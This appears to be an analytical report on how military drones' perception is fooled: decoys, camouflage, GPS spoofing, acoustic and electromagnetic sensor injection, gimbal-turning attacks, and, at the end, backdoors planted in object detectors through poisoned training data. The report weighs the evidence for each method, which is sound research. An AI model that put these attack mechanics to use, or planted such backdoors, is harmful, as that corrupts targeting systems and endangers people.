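A month after the first tyres, painted outlines of Tu-95s appeared on the concrete at Engels. One had painted tyres, according to Payne (2023), in *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron*. British intelligence later identified painted fighters at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and the same tactic at at least 12 other bases, as Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* reports. Payne thought the main aim was probably to fool satellites and so disrupt strike planning. In The War Zone's view, Russia also wanted to lure imaging seekers away from real aircraft. Both explanations are inferences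 by outside analysts, and neither is supported by measurements of the paint's effect.

Mind.ua's *At the Engels airfield, Russians draw bombers on the ground* notes that the painted bombers at Engels attracted attention because they cast no shadows, unlike the real ones nearby. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, a tail fin 12 metres high casts a shadow of 12 / tan 40° = 14 metres. At 40 centimetres of ground per pixel, that is about 36 pixels, which a detector could easily use if it were trained to. In Crimea, the Russians undermined their own decoys by parking an attack helicopter on top of a painted Su-30, as shown in a photograph in The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024).

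A more recent strike may have hit a painted decoy. In March 2026 Israel's armed forces posted infrared video of a strike on what they described as an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Painted Iran Helicopter?* (2026) reports that some viewers thought the target was a drawing because it looked the same after the explosion, while others replied that a painting could hardly reproduce the heat pattern, including the cool shadows. The heat pattern is good evidence but not conclusive, since light and dark paint also warm differently in the sun. Even if the target was a painting, the video doesn't show whether a person or software took it for a helicopter.

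### Plywood guns and inflatable tanks

Decoy vehicles in Ukraine have drawn fire. In August 2022 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Press Herald) described wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official said that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. *Masters of illusion* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) gives a price of $6.5 million per Kalibr, so ten would be worth $65 million. An American diplomat said that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. This fits the official's account, though Russia may also have been exaggerating.

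A plywood copy of the M777 howitzer costs $500 to $600, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, and Russia often attacks these copies with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000. Pavlo Narozhny, whose volunteer group makes the copies, claims that one survived at least 14 Lancets over more than a year because soldiers kept repairing it with sticky tape and screws.

These figures come from officials and manufacturers, who have an incentive to report successes. They don't include the number of decoys that drew no fire, so a success rate can't be calculated. The decoys also mostly fooled people rather than machines. Soldiers add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets to make a position convincing, and an officer told the BBC that a visiting Ukrainian commander once took decoy artillery for real and asked who had ordered it there. It is unknown whether the same details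 matter to a machine-vision detector.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published by War on the Rocks, presents the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as its author's own proposal, "not an observed result". He fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, so he makes this concession despite a commercial interest in their success. He expects any advantage to be short-lived, because an opponent can retrain a classifier on decoys it has already identified.

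### The Marines and the cardboard box

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. His account is based on that of DARPA's Phil Root. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the centre of a traffic circle.

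The system detected none of the eight Marines. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The system had been trained for six days on people walking. A detector trained only to find people would not be expected to mark a box, even a moving one. A human guard would find the box suspicious because boxes don't normally move, and a simple motion sensor would detect the movement.

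Eight attempts are a small sample. If they were independent, the true detection rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, despite zero detections. Two pairs moved together, so there were at most six independent attempts, which raises the limit to 39%. The story also lacks a control, because it gives no detection rate for Marines who walked upright that day. A system that missed everyone would have produced the same result.

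The explanation is still convincing, because the failure is a plain case of distribution shift. Training on people who crawl, roll and carry things would probably have defeated some of these tricks. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the test did not represent what such systems could do in 2023. The sensor stood on the ground, so the result can't be applied directly to a drone.

### Heat, radar and movement

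Thermal cameras and radar can reveal a decoy that looks real in ordinary camera images. The decoy has no warm engine, and its thin plywood or fabric skin cools soon after sunset, while several tonnes of steel stay warm longer. Radio waves pass through much of an inflatable tank but bounce off a real one.

A drone's movement also helps distinguish a real aircraft from a painted one. Suppose the camera of the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, points straight down from 100 metres while the drone flies 20 metres. The ground shifts by 1,000 × 20 / 100 = 200 pixels in the image. The top of a 12-metre tail fin is only 88 metres from the camera, so it shifts by 227 pixels. A painted fin shifts by 200 pixels, like the concrete around it. This check exposes flat decoys but not inflatable ones, which have the right height. Observation over several days may expose inflatable decoys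 if they never drive off or receive supplies.

Decoy makers respond by adding the missing signals. The BBC reports that the Russian firm Rusbal sells radar reflectors and decoys that imitate engine heat and soldiers' radio traffic. Volunteers in Novosibirsk wrap dummy soldiers in heating wire and put jackets over it. A metal reflector much smaller than a tank can return a strong radar signal because its shape sends the waves back toward the radar. Imaging radar is harder to fool because a tank reflects from many points along its hull, while a single reflector appears as one bright spot.

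China now supplies decoys too. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) summarises a Telegraph investigation into a manufacturer called Gauss, which advertises inflatable tanks and aircraft with imitated heat and radio signatures. Some of the inflatable aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The Ukrainian outlet TSN describes a Gauss advertising video in which a saleswoman says that a customer who had ordered 500 inflatable tanks came back for heating pads and metallic paint. These are sales claims, not test results, and TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* notes that how well the decoys work depends on how convincingly they reproduce the real signatures.

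Cheap inflatable decoys may already be becoming less effective. Britain sends Ukraine lifelike flat-packed decoys, and Euromaidan Press, citing *The Times*, reports that Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatables from real equipment. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted in 2024 that algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. Neither account gives an error rate.

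### Testing several sensors from a drone

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, measured how much extra sensors improve detection. They put three cameras on a drone and photographed camouflaged scale models of tanks, missile vehicles and a jeep. One camera recorded heat. A multispectral camera recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, in which green paint and green leaves can look different. The third recorded polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on the material and smoothness of the reflecting surface. The targets covered 0.014% to 0.031% of the polarisation image, or roughly 700 to 1,500 pixels.

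The team trained a separate detector for each camera and combined their boxes by a vote. The system accepted a target if detectors for at least two cameras marked the same place with the same label. It accepted a box from a single camera only if its score was above 0.75.

| Input | Share of targets found | Share of boxes that were right | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 52.2% | 87.3% | 73.1% |
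| Multispectral | 58.6% | 92.3% | 75.7% |
| Polarisation | 61.6% | 91.7% | 77.2% |
| All three in one detector | 63.6% | 92.1% | 78.3% |
| Vote between three detectors | 70.4% | 89.9% | 82.7% |

The vote found more targets than any single camera but still missed three in ten. The size of the gain is slightly uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives an average precision of 73.8% for polarisation alone.

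The infrared detector missed a metal tank in one example, which may seem odd for a sensor that is supposed to reveal tanks. Bare metal radiates little of its own heat and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings. If $\varepsilon$ is its emissivity (the share of the maximum possible heat radiation that it gives off), $T$ its temperature and $T_s$ the temperature of what it reflects, both in kelvin, the camera measures roughly

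$$T_{apparent} = \left(\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)T_s^4\right)^{1/4}$$

To a thermal camera, metal at 47 °C with an emissivity of 0.2, reflecting surroundings at 7 °C, appears to be at 16 °C. It would be almost invisible against ground at 16 °C. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of about 0.9, so a painted surface in the same conditions appears to be at 44 °C. A real tank with ordinary paint may therefore be easier to detect by its heat than bare metal.

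The dataset contains metal and plastic versions of the same vehicles, which is close to a test of real equipment against decoys. The team suggests that polarisation helps tell metal targets from plastic decoys, but doesn't report how often the detectors confused the two. A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for spotting decoys. It works well against random errors, because two sensors rarely make the same one, but a decoy built to fool two of the three sensors would pass. Requiring all three to agree would reject more decoys, but also more real vehicles.

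### Camouflage as a training problem

Camouflage can cause errors even when the vehicle is in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on photographs of seven of these kinds. Average precision fell from 86.6% without camouflage to 56.8% with it. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one kind from another.

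The team next used an image-editing model, Qwen, to add camouflage to the training photographs. For comparison, they covered parts of the same photographs with black bars. These are the average precisions on real photographs:

| Added to the training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
| Black bars | 87.5% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
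| Camouflage drawn by Qwen | 87.7% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |

Branches and nets hide a vehicle's edges and break up its outline. A multispectral cover, designed to conceal a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, mostly changes the surface texture and leaves the shape recognisable to an ordinary camera. The team tested these covers on only four kinds of vehicle, so the column for them isn't fully comparable with the others.

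Artificial camouflage raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8% to 69.9%. The black bars alone raised it to 62.6%, so nearly half of the improvement could come from learning to recognise partly hidden vehicles, whatever hides them. Qwen drew multispectral covers poorly at first. After the team adapted it with 14 image pairs, the score for these covers rose to 76.5%. Using a larger share of artificial images raised that score to 79.8% but lowered the overall score.

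This is relevant to Moore's complaint about retraining, because a team that sees a new kind of camouflage may need only a few pictures of it to produce hundreds of training examples. But the photographs in the study were close-ups, taken mostly from the ground. In a drone's image, a vehicle may cover so few pixels that branches hide it entirely, and more training wouldn't restore the missing detail.

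### How many strikes go to decoys

Suppose a drone searches an area with $R$ real guns and $D$ decoys, and attacks at random one of the objects its classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts a share $t$ of the real guns and a share $q$ of the decoys, the share of strikes that decoys draw off is

$$s = \frac{qD}{qD + tR}$$

Take ten real guns, of which the classifier accepts 90%:

| Decoys | Accepts 90% of decoys | Accepts 45% | Accepts 9% |
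|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 23% |
| 90 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

If a classifier mistakes a tenth as many decoys for guns, the defender needs ten times as many decoys to draw off the same share of strikes. At $600 per decoy, drawing off half the strikes costs $6,000 if the classifier can't distinguish decoys from guns and $60,000 if it mistakes only 9% of decoys for guns.

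Decoys can protect real guns even when the classifier rejects most of the decoys. Suppose an engineer raises the score threshold so that the classifier accepts 9% of decoys instead of 45%, but ignores 40% of real guns instead of 10%. With 30 decoys and 10 real guns, the decoys still draw 31% of strikes, down from 60%.

Whether a decoy costs the attacker more than the defender depends on the weapon used against it. A $35,000 Lancet that destroys a $600 decoy is a clear loss for the attacker. War on the Rocks cites a Ukrainian commander's figure of $400 for a mass-produced FPV drone, excluding the explosive and any special sensor. At that price, the decoy costs more than the drone, and an elaborate inflatable at $10,000 or more costs far more. The defender then gains only if the decoy saves a real gun or delays the attacker.

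The price of the drone also determines whether a better sensor is worth buying. With 30 decoys that the classifier can't tell from guns, only one strike in four is aimed at a gun, so a $400 drone costs $1,600 per strike on a real target. An FPV drone with a thermal camera cost about $2,500 in 2024, according to War on the Rocks. If that camera cut the share of accepted decoys to 9%, the cost per real strike would be $3,250, so the attacker would do better to keep using the $400 drones. For a $35,000 drone, spending an extra $2,000 for the same improvement would lower the cost per real strike from $140,000 to about $48,000. An attacker with cheap drones might instead put the better sensors on one reconnaissance aircraft that selects targets for many drones.

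The same calculation applies to air defences that identify targets by radar. Ukrainian air force spokesman Yuri Ihnat told the BBC that about half the drones in recent Russian attacks were imitations, which look the same as armed Shahed drones on Ukrainian radar. If there are equal numbers of each and defenders can't tell them apart, half the interceptors go to decoys. Such a decoy costs less than $10,000, according to War on the Rocks. Shooting it down with a Western missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500.

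## False signals to cameras, motion sensors and satellite navigation

Decoys put a false object in front of a camera that works properly, but an attacker can also disturb the sensors themselves. A gyroscope may then measure a turn that never happened, or a satellite receiver may compute the wrong position. The drone can end up in the wrong place or point its camera the wrong way even if its detector and tracker make no mistakes.

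Armies routinely jam satellite navigation. The attacks on motion sensors, cameras and wiring were laboratory experiments, mostly with the source of the disturbance within a few metres of the drone.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. Jamming blocks the signals with noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals have no encryption or authentication. A receiver will therefore lock on to a stronger false signal and compute whatever position the attacker chooses.

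Suppose a drone is hovering over a fixed point when false signals shift its computed position 20 metres east. The flight controller corrects for this by flying the drone 20 metres west. The computed position is then back on the fixed point, but the drone is actually 20 metres west of it.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) mentions that spoofing interfered with the mission of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. According to the survey, cryptographic signatures in future satellite signals should make forgery harder, but they would not protect against jamming. It describes classifiers trained to recognise spoofing as a less certain defence, because few datasets cover the variety of possible attacks, small drones have little computing power to spare, and the classifiers are hard to test in real flight.

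Most defences for single drones ignore false position shifts of up to 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors are just as large. A lone drone can usually tolerate such a shift, but in a tight swarm 10 metres may be the whole gap between two aircraft. Comparing positions within the swarm doesn't reveal the attack if the false signals shift every drone by the same amount, since the distances between them stay correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) treats this as a structural blind spot and proposes absolute anchors, which are position references outside the swarm.

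### Matching the ground to a stored map

A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its motion sensors. The software adds up the measured accelerations to get a speed, and adds up the speeds to get a distance. A constant error $b$ in the acceleration therefore grows with the square of the time $t$:

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2$$

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Many drones also use a camera to measure their movement over the ground, a method called visual odometry. This slows the growth of the error, but small mistakes still add up.

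Matching the camera image to a stored map can remove the accumulated error. *SWA-PF* (2025) describes two common methods. Template matching compares the image with a satellite map pixel by pixel. Feature matching looks for distinctive points in both, such as the corner of a road junction, and computes the drone's position from them. A particle filter can use either method. It starts with many guesses about the drone's position and favours those where the map fits the image best. As the drone flies, the guesses should gather in one place.

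A drone that navigates by matching camera images to satellite photographs needs the ground to look roughly as it did when it was photographed. Snow hides the edges of roads and fields. Crops change a field from brown to green to yellow, and neighbouring fields may look alike. Open water has no fixed features to match. At night an ordinary camera records too little light, and a thermal camera records heat patterns that may not resemble a daylight map. Shelling destroys buildings that would have been the best landmarks and that still appear on the map.

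The height of buildings and terrain causes errors in camera-based positioning even when the scene has not changed since it was mapped. Many systems assume the ground is flat, which is often wrong at low altitude, according to *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026). If a camera views a roof 20 metres high at 30 degrees from vertical, the roof appears 20 × tan 30° = 11.5 metres from its position on the map. Detailed elevation data would correct this, but free global datasets are much coarser than the satellite images.

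Some newer systems rely on features that change slowly. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches the shapes of buildings to maps of their footprints, which works only where there are buildings. *SASGeo* (2026) accounts for the stability of map features, but it is so far a proof of concept on synthetic data.

In good conditions, position estimates are now accurate enough for many tasks. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) reports an average three-dimensional error of 5.88 metres over 55 kilometres of flight, with every route located to within 50 metres. The method uses map labels to discard unreliable matches, such as those on tall buildings. All eight test sites are in Austin, Texas, where snow is rare and the mapped buildings are still standing.

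*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes the system that won a German competition for flight without satellite navigation. The system compares changes in height with a stored height map. On one test flight, its initial position estimate was off by 32 metres. It corrected the error by the end of the flight, after trees came into view. The drone needed to fly past features of distinctive height, which a wheat field or a lake doesn't provide.

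Average errors can also hide the worst failures. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts an error below 25 metres as a success and one above 50 metres as drift, and excludes drift from its average. If a drone is 8 metres off for 90% of a flight and 300 metres off for the rest, this method gives an average error of 8 metres, but the average over the whole flight is about 37 metres. For a drone that attacks a target at the end of its flight, the 300-metre error matters more than either average.

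### From a wrong position to a wrong target

Suppose a drone has orders to search the ground within 200 metres of a stored point and attack a fuel tank there. If its position is off by a distance $e$, it searches a circle of the same radius $R$ around the wrong point. The share of the intended area that it still covers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arccos x - x\sqrt{1-x^2}\right), \qquad x = \frac{e}{2R}$$

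| Position error | Share of the intended area searched |
|---|---|
| 6 m | 98% |
| 50 m | 84% |
| 200 m | 39% |
| 400 m or more | 0% |

With a position error of 400 metres, the drone searches entirely the wrong area. If that area contains a dairy with a steel tank, the detector may correctly draw a box around the tank and label it "storage tank" with a score of 0.95. The score doesn't measure whether the drone is over the right site, so neither a better detector nor a higher confidence threshold would prevent the attack on the dairy.

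An error in the drone's estimated position also shifts the limits that people draw on a map. A drone that relies on such a map, as the one in the Swedish test did, compares the boundary with its own estimate of its position, so an error of 400 metres moves the permitted area by 400 metres. The danger is greatest when the target looks like many other things, as tanks and lorries do. A drone looking for a rare kind of radar would probably find nothing resembling its target in the wrong area.

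### Sound that disturbs motion sensors

A small gyroscope contains a tiny mass on springs that vibrates constantly. When the drone turns, a sideways force pushes the mass off its line. For a mass $m$ with speed $v$ and a spring of stiffness $k$, a sideways displacement $x$ corresponds to a turning rate of

$$\omega = \frac{kx}{2mv}$$

Sound at the right pitch can also make the mass swing sideways. The sensor converts any displacement into a turning rate, so the flight controller receives a reading of a rotation that isn't happening and changes the motor speeds to stop it.

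In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope and disturbed seven of them with sound. They built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker on each. One drone crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying normally. Its gyroscope reacted to the sound only around the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetometer to measure its heading.

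The first drone crashed in all 20 trials, which puts its true crash rate above 86% with 95% confidence, but the result can't be applied to other drones. The team found that the flight software used the gyroscope's raw readings without checking them. Large false readings also overwhelmed the pilot's commands, so raising the throttle during the attack did not help.

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that a plain tone makes an inertial sensor's readings swing in both directions. This can bring down a drone but can't steer it. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) showed that false readings from inertial sensors can also influence what a device does.

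Foam or a solid casing around the sensor weakens the sound. In Son and colleagues' tests, a barrier cut the effect to between 16% and 60% of its original size, depending on the axis. But enclosing the electronics can make them overheat.

Software can remove some of the false vibration that sound attacks add to a drone's motion sensor readings. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, found that slightly uneven timing makes these attacks much more dangerous. A flight controller reads its sensors at nearly regular intervals. If the intervals were exactly regular, the false vibration would often appear as a single tone that an ordinary filter could remove. Small delays spread it across the same frequencies as the drone's real movements, which the filter has to let through. Earlier recovery methods worked for only a few seconds or needed a second sensor that the sound had not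 affected. The team trained a neural network to reconstruct the clean readings from the noisy ones without a second sensor, and tested it in simulations and on physical sensors.

### Sound that turns the camera

Many of the stabilisers that keep a drone's camera steady have their own gyroscopes. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, used sound to make an image stabiliser blur pictures, which caused errors in object detection. Their tests used a smartphone rather than a drone.

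*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a drone that follows a person. The drone's camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancels out the drone's movements. False gyroscope readings make the gimbal turn the camera towards a second person nearby. The tracker is designed for a target that moves only slightly between frames, so after the image shifts suddenly it may mark the wrong person as its target.

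In 1,080 simulated attacks on five trackers and two gimbals, the tracking box moved to the second person and stayed there in 75.0% of runs, and the tracker lost both people in another 18.6%. Trackers designed to cope with lookalikes or an unsteady camera switched more often than the simplest one, because they found the second person instead of losing both. The trackers' confidence scores stayed about the same throughout, so they could not be used to detect the attack.

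Li and colleagues also ran the trackers without an attack, in calm air and in gusty wind. SORT, the simplest tracker, switched or lost its target in 24% of the calm runs and 75% of the windy ones. The rate under attack was about 95%, but gusty wind alone could account for much of that. Switches are better evidence of the attack's effect, because SORT switched targets in 11% of the calm runs and none of the windy ones, compared with 56% to 59% under attack.

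The study reports an overall success rate of 95.5% in physical tests, averaged over eleven results. Ten of these come from a drone on a bench. The eleventh comes from ten flights of a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres with the sound source fixed to its gimbal. The drone's tracker switched from one person to the other in six flights and lost both people in two more. With only ten flights, the true switching rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

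The attacker must also study an identical gimbal beforehand, measure the positions of the drone and both people during the flight, and keep the second person close to the first. In simulation, doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second made the attack less successful, because the same turn of the camera then moves the image half as far between frames. The higher rate helps only if the onboard computer can process the frames that quickly.

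### Misleading ground and phantom obstacles

Many drones hold their position near the ground with a camera that points straight down. The software measures how far the picture has moved since the last frame, a quantity called optical flow. Teaching slides from the University of Padua's *Drones security and Privacy* point out the assumption behind this method, which is that the ground stands still. Any movement in the picture therefore counts as movement of the drone. At a height $h$ and with a focal length of $f$ pixels, a shift of $p$ pixels corresponds to

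$$\Delta = \frac{hp}{f}$$

For a downward-facing camera two metres above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image shift of 50 pixels corresponds to 10 centimetres on the ground. If a pattern on the floor slides 10 centimetres to the right, the software, which treats the floor as fixed, computes that the drone has drifted 10 centimetres to the left. It corrects by moving the drone to the right, so the drone follows the pattern.

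*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated that an attacker can control a drone by feeding its sensors false input. The survey *SoK* (2019) describes such an attack with a laser and a projector aimed at the surface below a flying drone. The attack probably works best indoors and at low height, because the projected pattern would have to dominate the camera's view. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip of ground 4 metres wide from 2 metres up, but 100 metres wide from 50 metres up. Outdoors, the drone can also measure its drift by satellite navigation, which a projector can't alter, but it loses this protection when the satellite signal is jammed.

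Some drones avoid obstacles with two cameras set side by side. A near object appears at noticeably different places in the two images and a distant one at almost the same place. If the cameras are $B$ metres apart and the difference is $\delta$ pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

With the same focal length and cameras 10 centimetres apart, an object is 20 metres away if its position differs by 5 pixels between the two images, and 2 metres away if it differs by 50. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how light shone at the cameras leaves bright shapes in both images. When the software matches shapes that don't belong together, it detects an object where there is none. A drone with obstacle avoidance may then stop or swerve.

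The published examples show false obstacles in the output of three depth-estimation networks, so the weakness isn't limited to one. The tests also included a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a drone whose design is several years old. The 6-metre criterion in the FlyTrap tests refers to this kind of attack. A sensor that times the echo of its own pulses would be a useful second source of distance measurements, because it doesn't need to match two pictures.

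### Interference with the wiring

Each motion sensor sends its readings to the flight controller along short electrical connections, which can pick up radio waves like an antenna. A strong enough signal corrupts the data in transit. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) used this effect in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* to disrupt the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer together, whatever their make.

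In simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground 1.07 seconds after the interference began. An object in free fall takes the same time, so the motors did nothing to slow the drone. The team then tested a drone it had built, held in a frame that let it hover and tilt safely. The drone's motor commands changed within 0.025 seconds, and some rotors stopped.

The evidence for commercial drones is weaker, because the team never brought down a hovering one. Disrupting their control boards took far more power, and one board required 100 watts at half a metre. Tests at such power had to be done in a shielded room, which also blocked satellite signals. The team's note *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* explains that one drone couldn't hover without those signals, and a DJI model needed more space than the room had. When the team tied the DJI down, it swung like a pendulum.

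The sound attacks show the same gap between the distance tested and the distance claimed:

| Attack | Position of the source in the tests | Longest range suggested, and the basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, sound | On the drone, 10 cm from the gyroscope | 37 m, calculated for a much louder source |
| Li and colleagues, sound | On the gimbal in flight, or about 10 cm below it on a bench | More than 100 m, inferred from other equipment |
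| Jang and colleagues, radio waves | Up to 2.4 m from a self-built drone | 100 m, estimated from a simulation |

Li and colleagues' contactless bench test placed the speaker 10 centimetres from the gimbal, which is too close to support their claim that an attacker needs no physical access to the drone. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so a speaker 10 metres away would have to produce 100 times the pressure to have the same effect.

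Jang and colleagues estimate that a radio-wave attack on commercial boards from 100 metres would require about 150 to 310 kilowatts. This may be too low. Far from an antenna, the required power grows with the square of the distance, so an attack that needs 100 watts at half a metre would need 4 megawatts at 100 metres. That rule is unreliable as close as half a metre, and antennas differ, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

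Metal shielding is effective. Even aluminium foil protected a control board in the team's tests. But metal can also trap heat, block the drone's own radio and disturb the magnetometer. Image sensors are also vulnerable to radio interference, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes a way to detect this interference.

### Cross-checks between sensors

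A drone can check its navigation sensors in the same way that VisionGuard checks speed, by comparing each reading $z$ with a prediction $\hat{z}$. The software raises an alarm if

$$|z - \hat{z}| > T$$

where $T$ is a limit that normal errors rarely exceed. A sudden jump of 200 metres in the satellite position fails this test at once. A slow change may not, because flight software usually adjusts its own estimate towards each new reading. If it moves the estimate by a share $K$ of the difference, and a false position drifts by $v$ metres per reading, the difference settles at $v/K$. For a hovering drone with $v$ = 0.5 metres and $K$ = 0.2, it stays at 2.5 metres, well inside the 10 metres that most defences ignore. After ten minutes at one reading a second, the position is 300 metres off.

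Motion sensors alone couldn't reliably reveal this error if they drifted by 1.8 kilometres in the same ten minutes, as in the earlier example. A map match with an error of 6 metres would reveal it immediately if the ground was recognisable and the software had not used the false position to select which part of the map to search.

A good way to detect false signals is to compare sensors that work on different physical principles. In the Banshee attack, the gimbal turns until its disturbed gyroscope measures no rotation, while the camera image slides sideways. Comparing the gyroscope reading with the image would reveal the fault. Li and colleagues consider this a promising defence, but warn that an attacker might falsify the visual measurement as well.

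Adding sensors helps much less if one disturbance affects them all. If two sensors each fail on 1% of flights and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of flights. If half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on at least 0.5% of flights, which is 50 times as often. The two sensors may also agree while both are wrong, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error.

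Son and colleagues' second drone survived because the sound did not affect its magnetometer's readings. Interference with the wiring corrupts those readings too. It also changes the motor commands within 0.025 seconds, faster than the checks that Jang and colleagues reviewed can respond. One of those checks needs 80 readings, and another needs an extra 0.2 seconds.

Natural conditions can also make several functions fail at once. A drone may use one camera to measure its drift, match the ground to a map and recognise its target, so fog can disable all three. If the drone is also being jammed, it may have no other way to check them.

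## Tampering with training data, stolen models and instructions in the scene

False sensor signals have to reach a drone in flight, but an opponent can also start earlier, by altering the pictures a detector learns from or by studying the model inside a captured drone. If a drone is directed by a model that can read text, words on a roof or a car may also change what the drone does. Ukrainian experts have read the code of a captured Russian drone, but the attacks described here come from experiments, which don't show that anyone has used them in battle.

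### Backdoors

Poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model learns an error. A backdoor is an error that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view. Suppose someone pastes a yellow triangle beside the trucks in some of a detector's training pictures and deletes those trucks' boxes from the labels. The detector then learns to mark trucks except when they are next to a yellow triangle.

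*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) defines the poisoning rate as

$$p = \frac{|D_s|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the training set and $D_s$ is the part that the attacker alters. A rate of 1% means 20 pictures in a set of 2,000 and 20,000 pictures in a set of two million. The small datasets that Ukrainian firms use are therefore easier to poison, but a person can also look through 2,000 pictures in a day.

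Hiding an object is only one possible effect. *BadDet* (2022) tested four, and counted success as follows:

| Effect of the trigger | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| The detector marks an object that isn't there | A box of the chosen class on the trigger |
| One object near the trigger gets the wrong label | A box that changes to the chosen class |
| All objects in the picture get the wrong label | A box that changes to the chosen class |
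| An object disappears | A box that vanishes or whose score falls below 0.5 |

An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of them did, the measured accuracy would be

$$A = (1-q)A_{clean} + qA_{trigger}$$

A detector with a backdoor might find 80% of vehicles in normal pictures and none when the trigger is in view. Even if one test picture in 1,000 contained the trigger, the measured rate would be 79.92%, a difference nobody would notice. Engineers could test for the backdoor directly only if they knew what the trigger looked like.

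*Detector Collapse* (2024) trained backdoored detectors on two standard collections of everyday photographs. Their average precision showed no apparent decline on normal pictures, but on pictures with the trigger it fell almost to zero under one version of the attack and below 15% under another, which means that the detector missed most objects. The first version also made the detector take roughly seven to ten times as long to process each triggered picture. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and normally needs 30 milliseconds per image would then travel four to six metres before each result instead of 0.6.

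Altered pictures alone don't always work this well. *BadDet+* (2026) compared several methods of making objects disappear and found that, for some of them, a higher poisoning rate made the attack only modestly more successful and substantially reduced normal accuracy, which an ordinary test would catch. *BadDet+* therefore adds a term to the training loss. An attacker can do this only by training the model, not by slipping pictures into someone else's dataset. On YOLO, however, the extra term made the attack weaker than the older *BadDet* method. Much of Ukraine's drone software builds on YOLO, so an attacker there may have less need to control the training.

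An attacker could train a model with a backdoor and publish it for others to download. A drone maker would then retrain it on its own footage, which may weaken the backdoor without removing it, because the footage contains no correctly labeled examples of the trigger. A checksum confirms that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but it can't show whether that file contains a backdoor.

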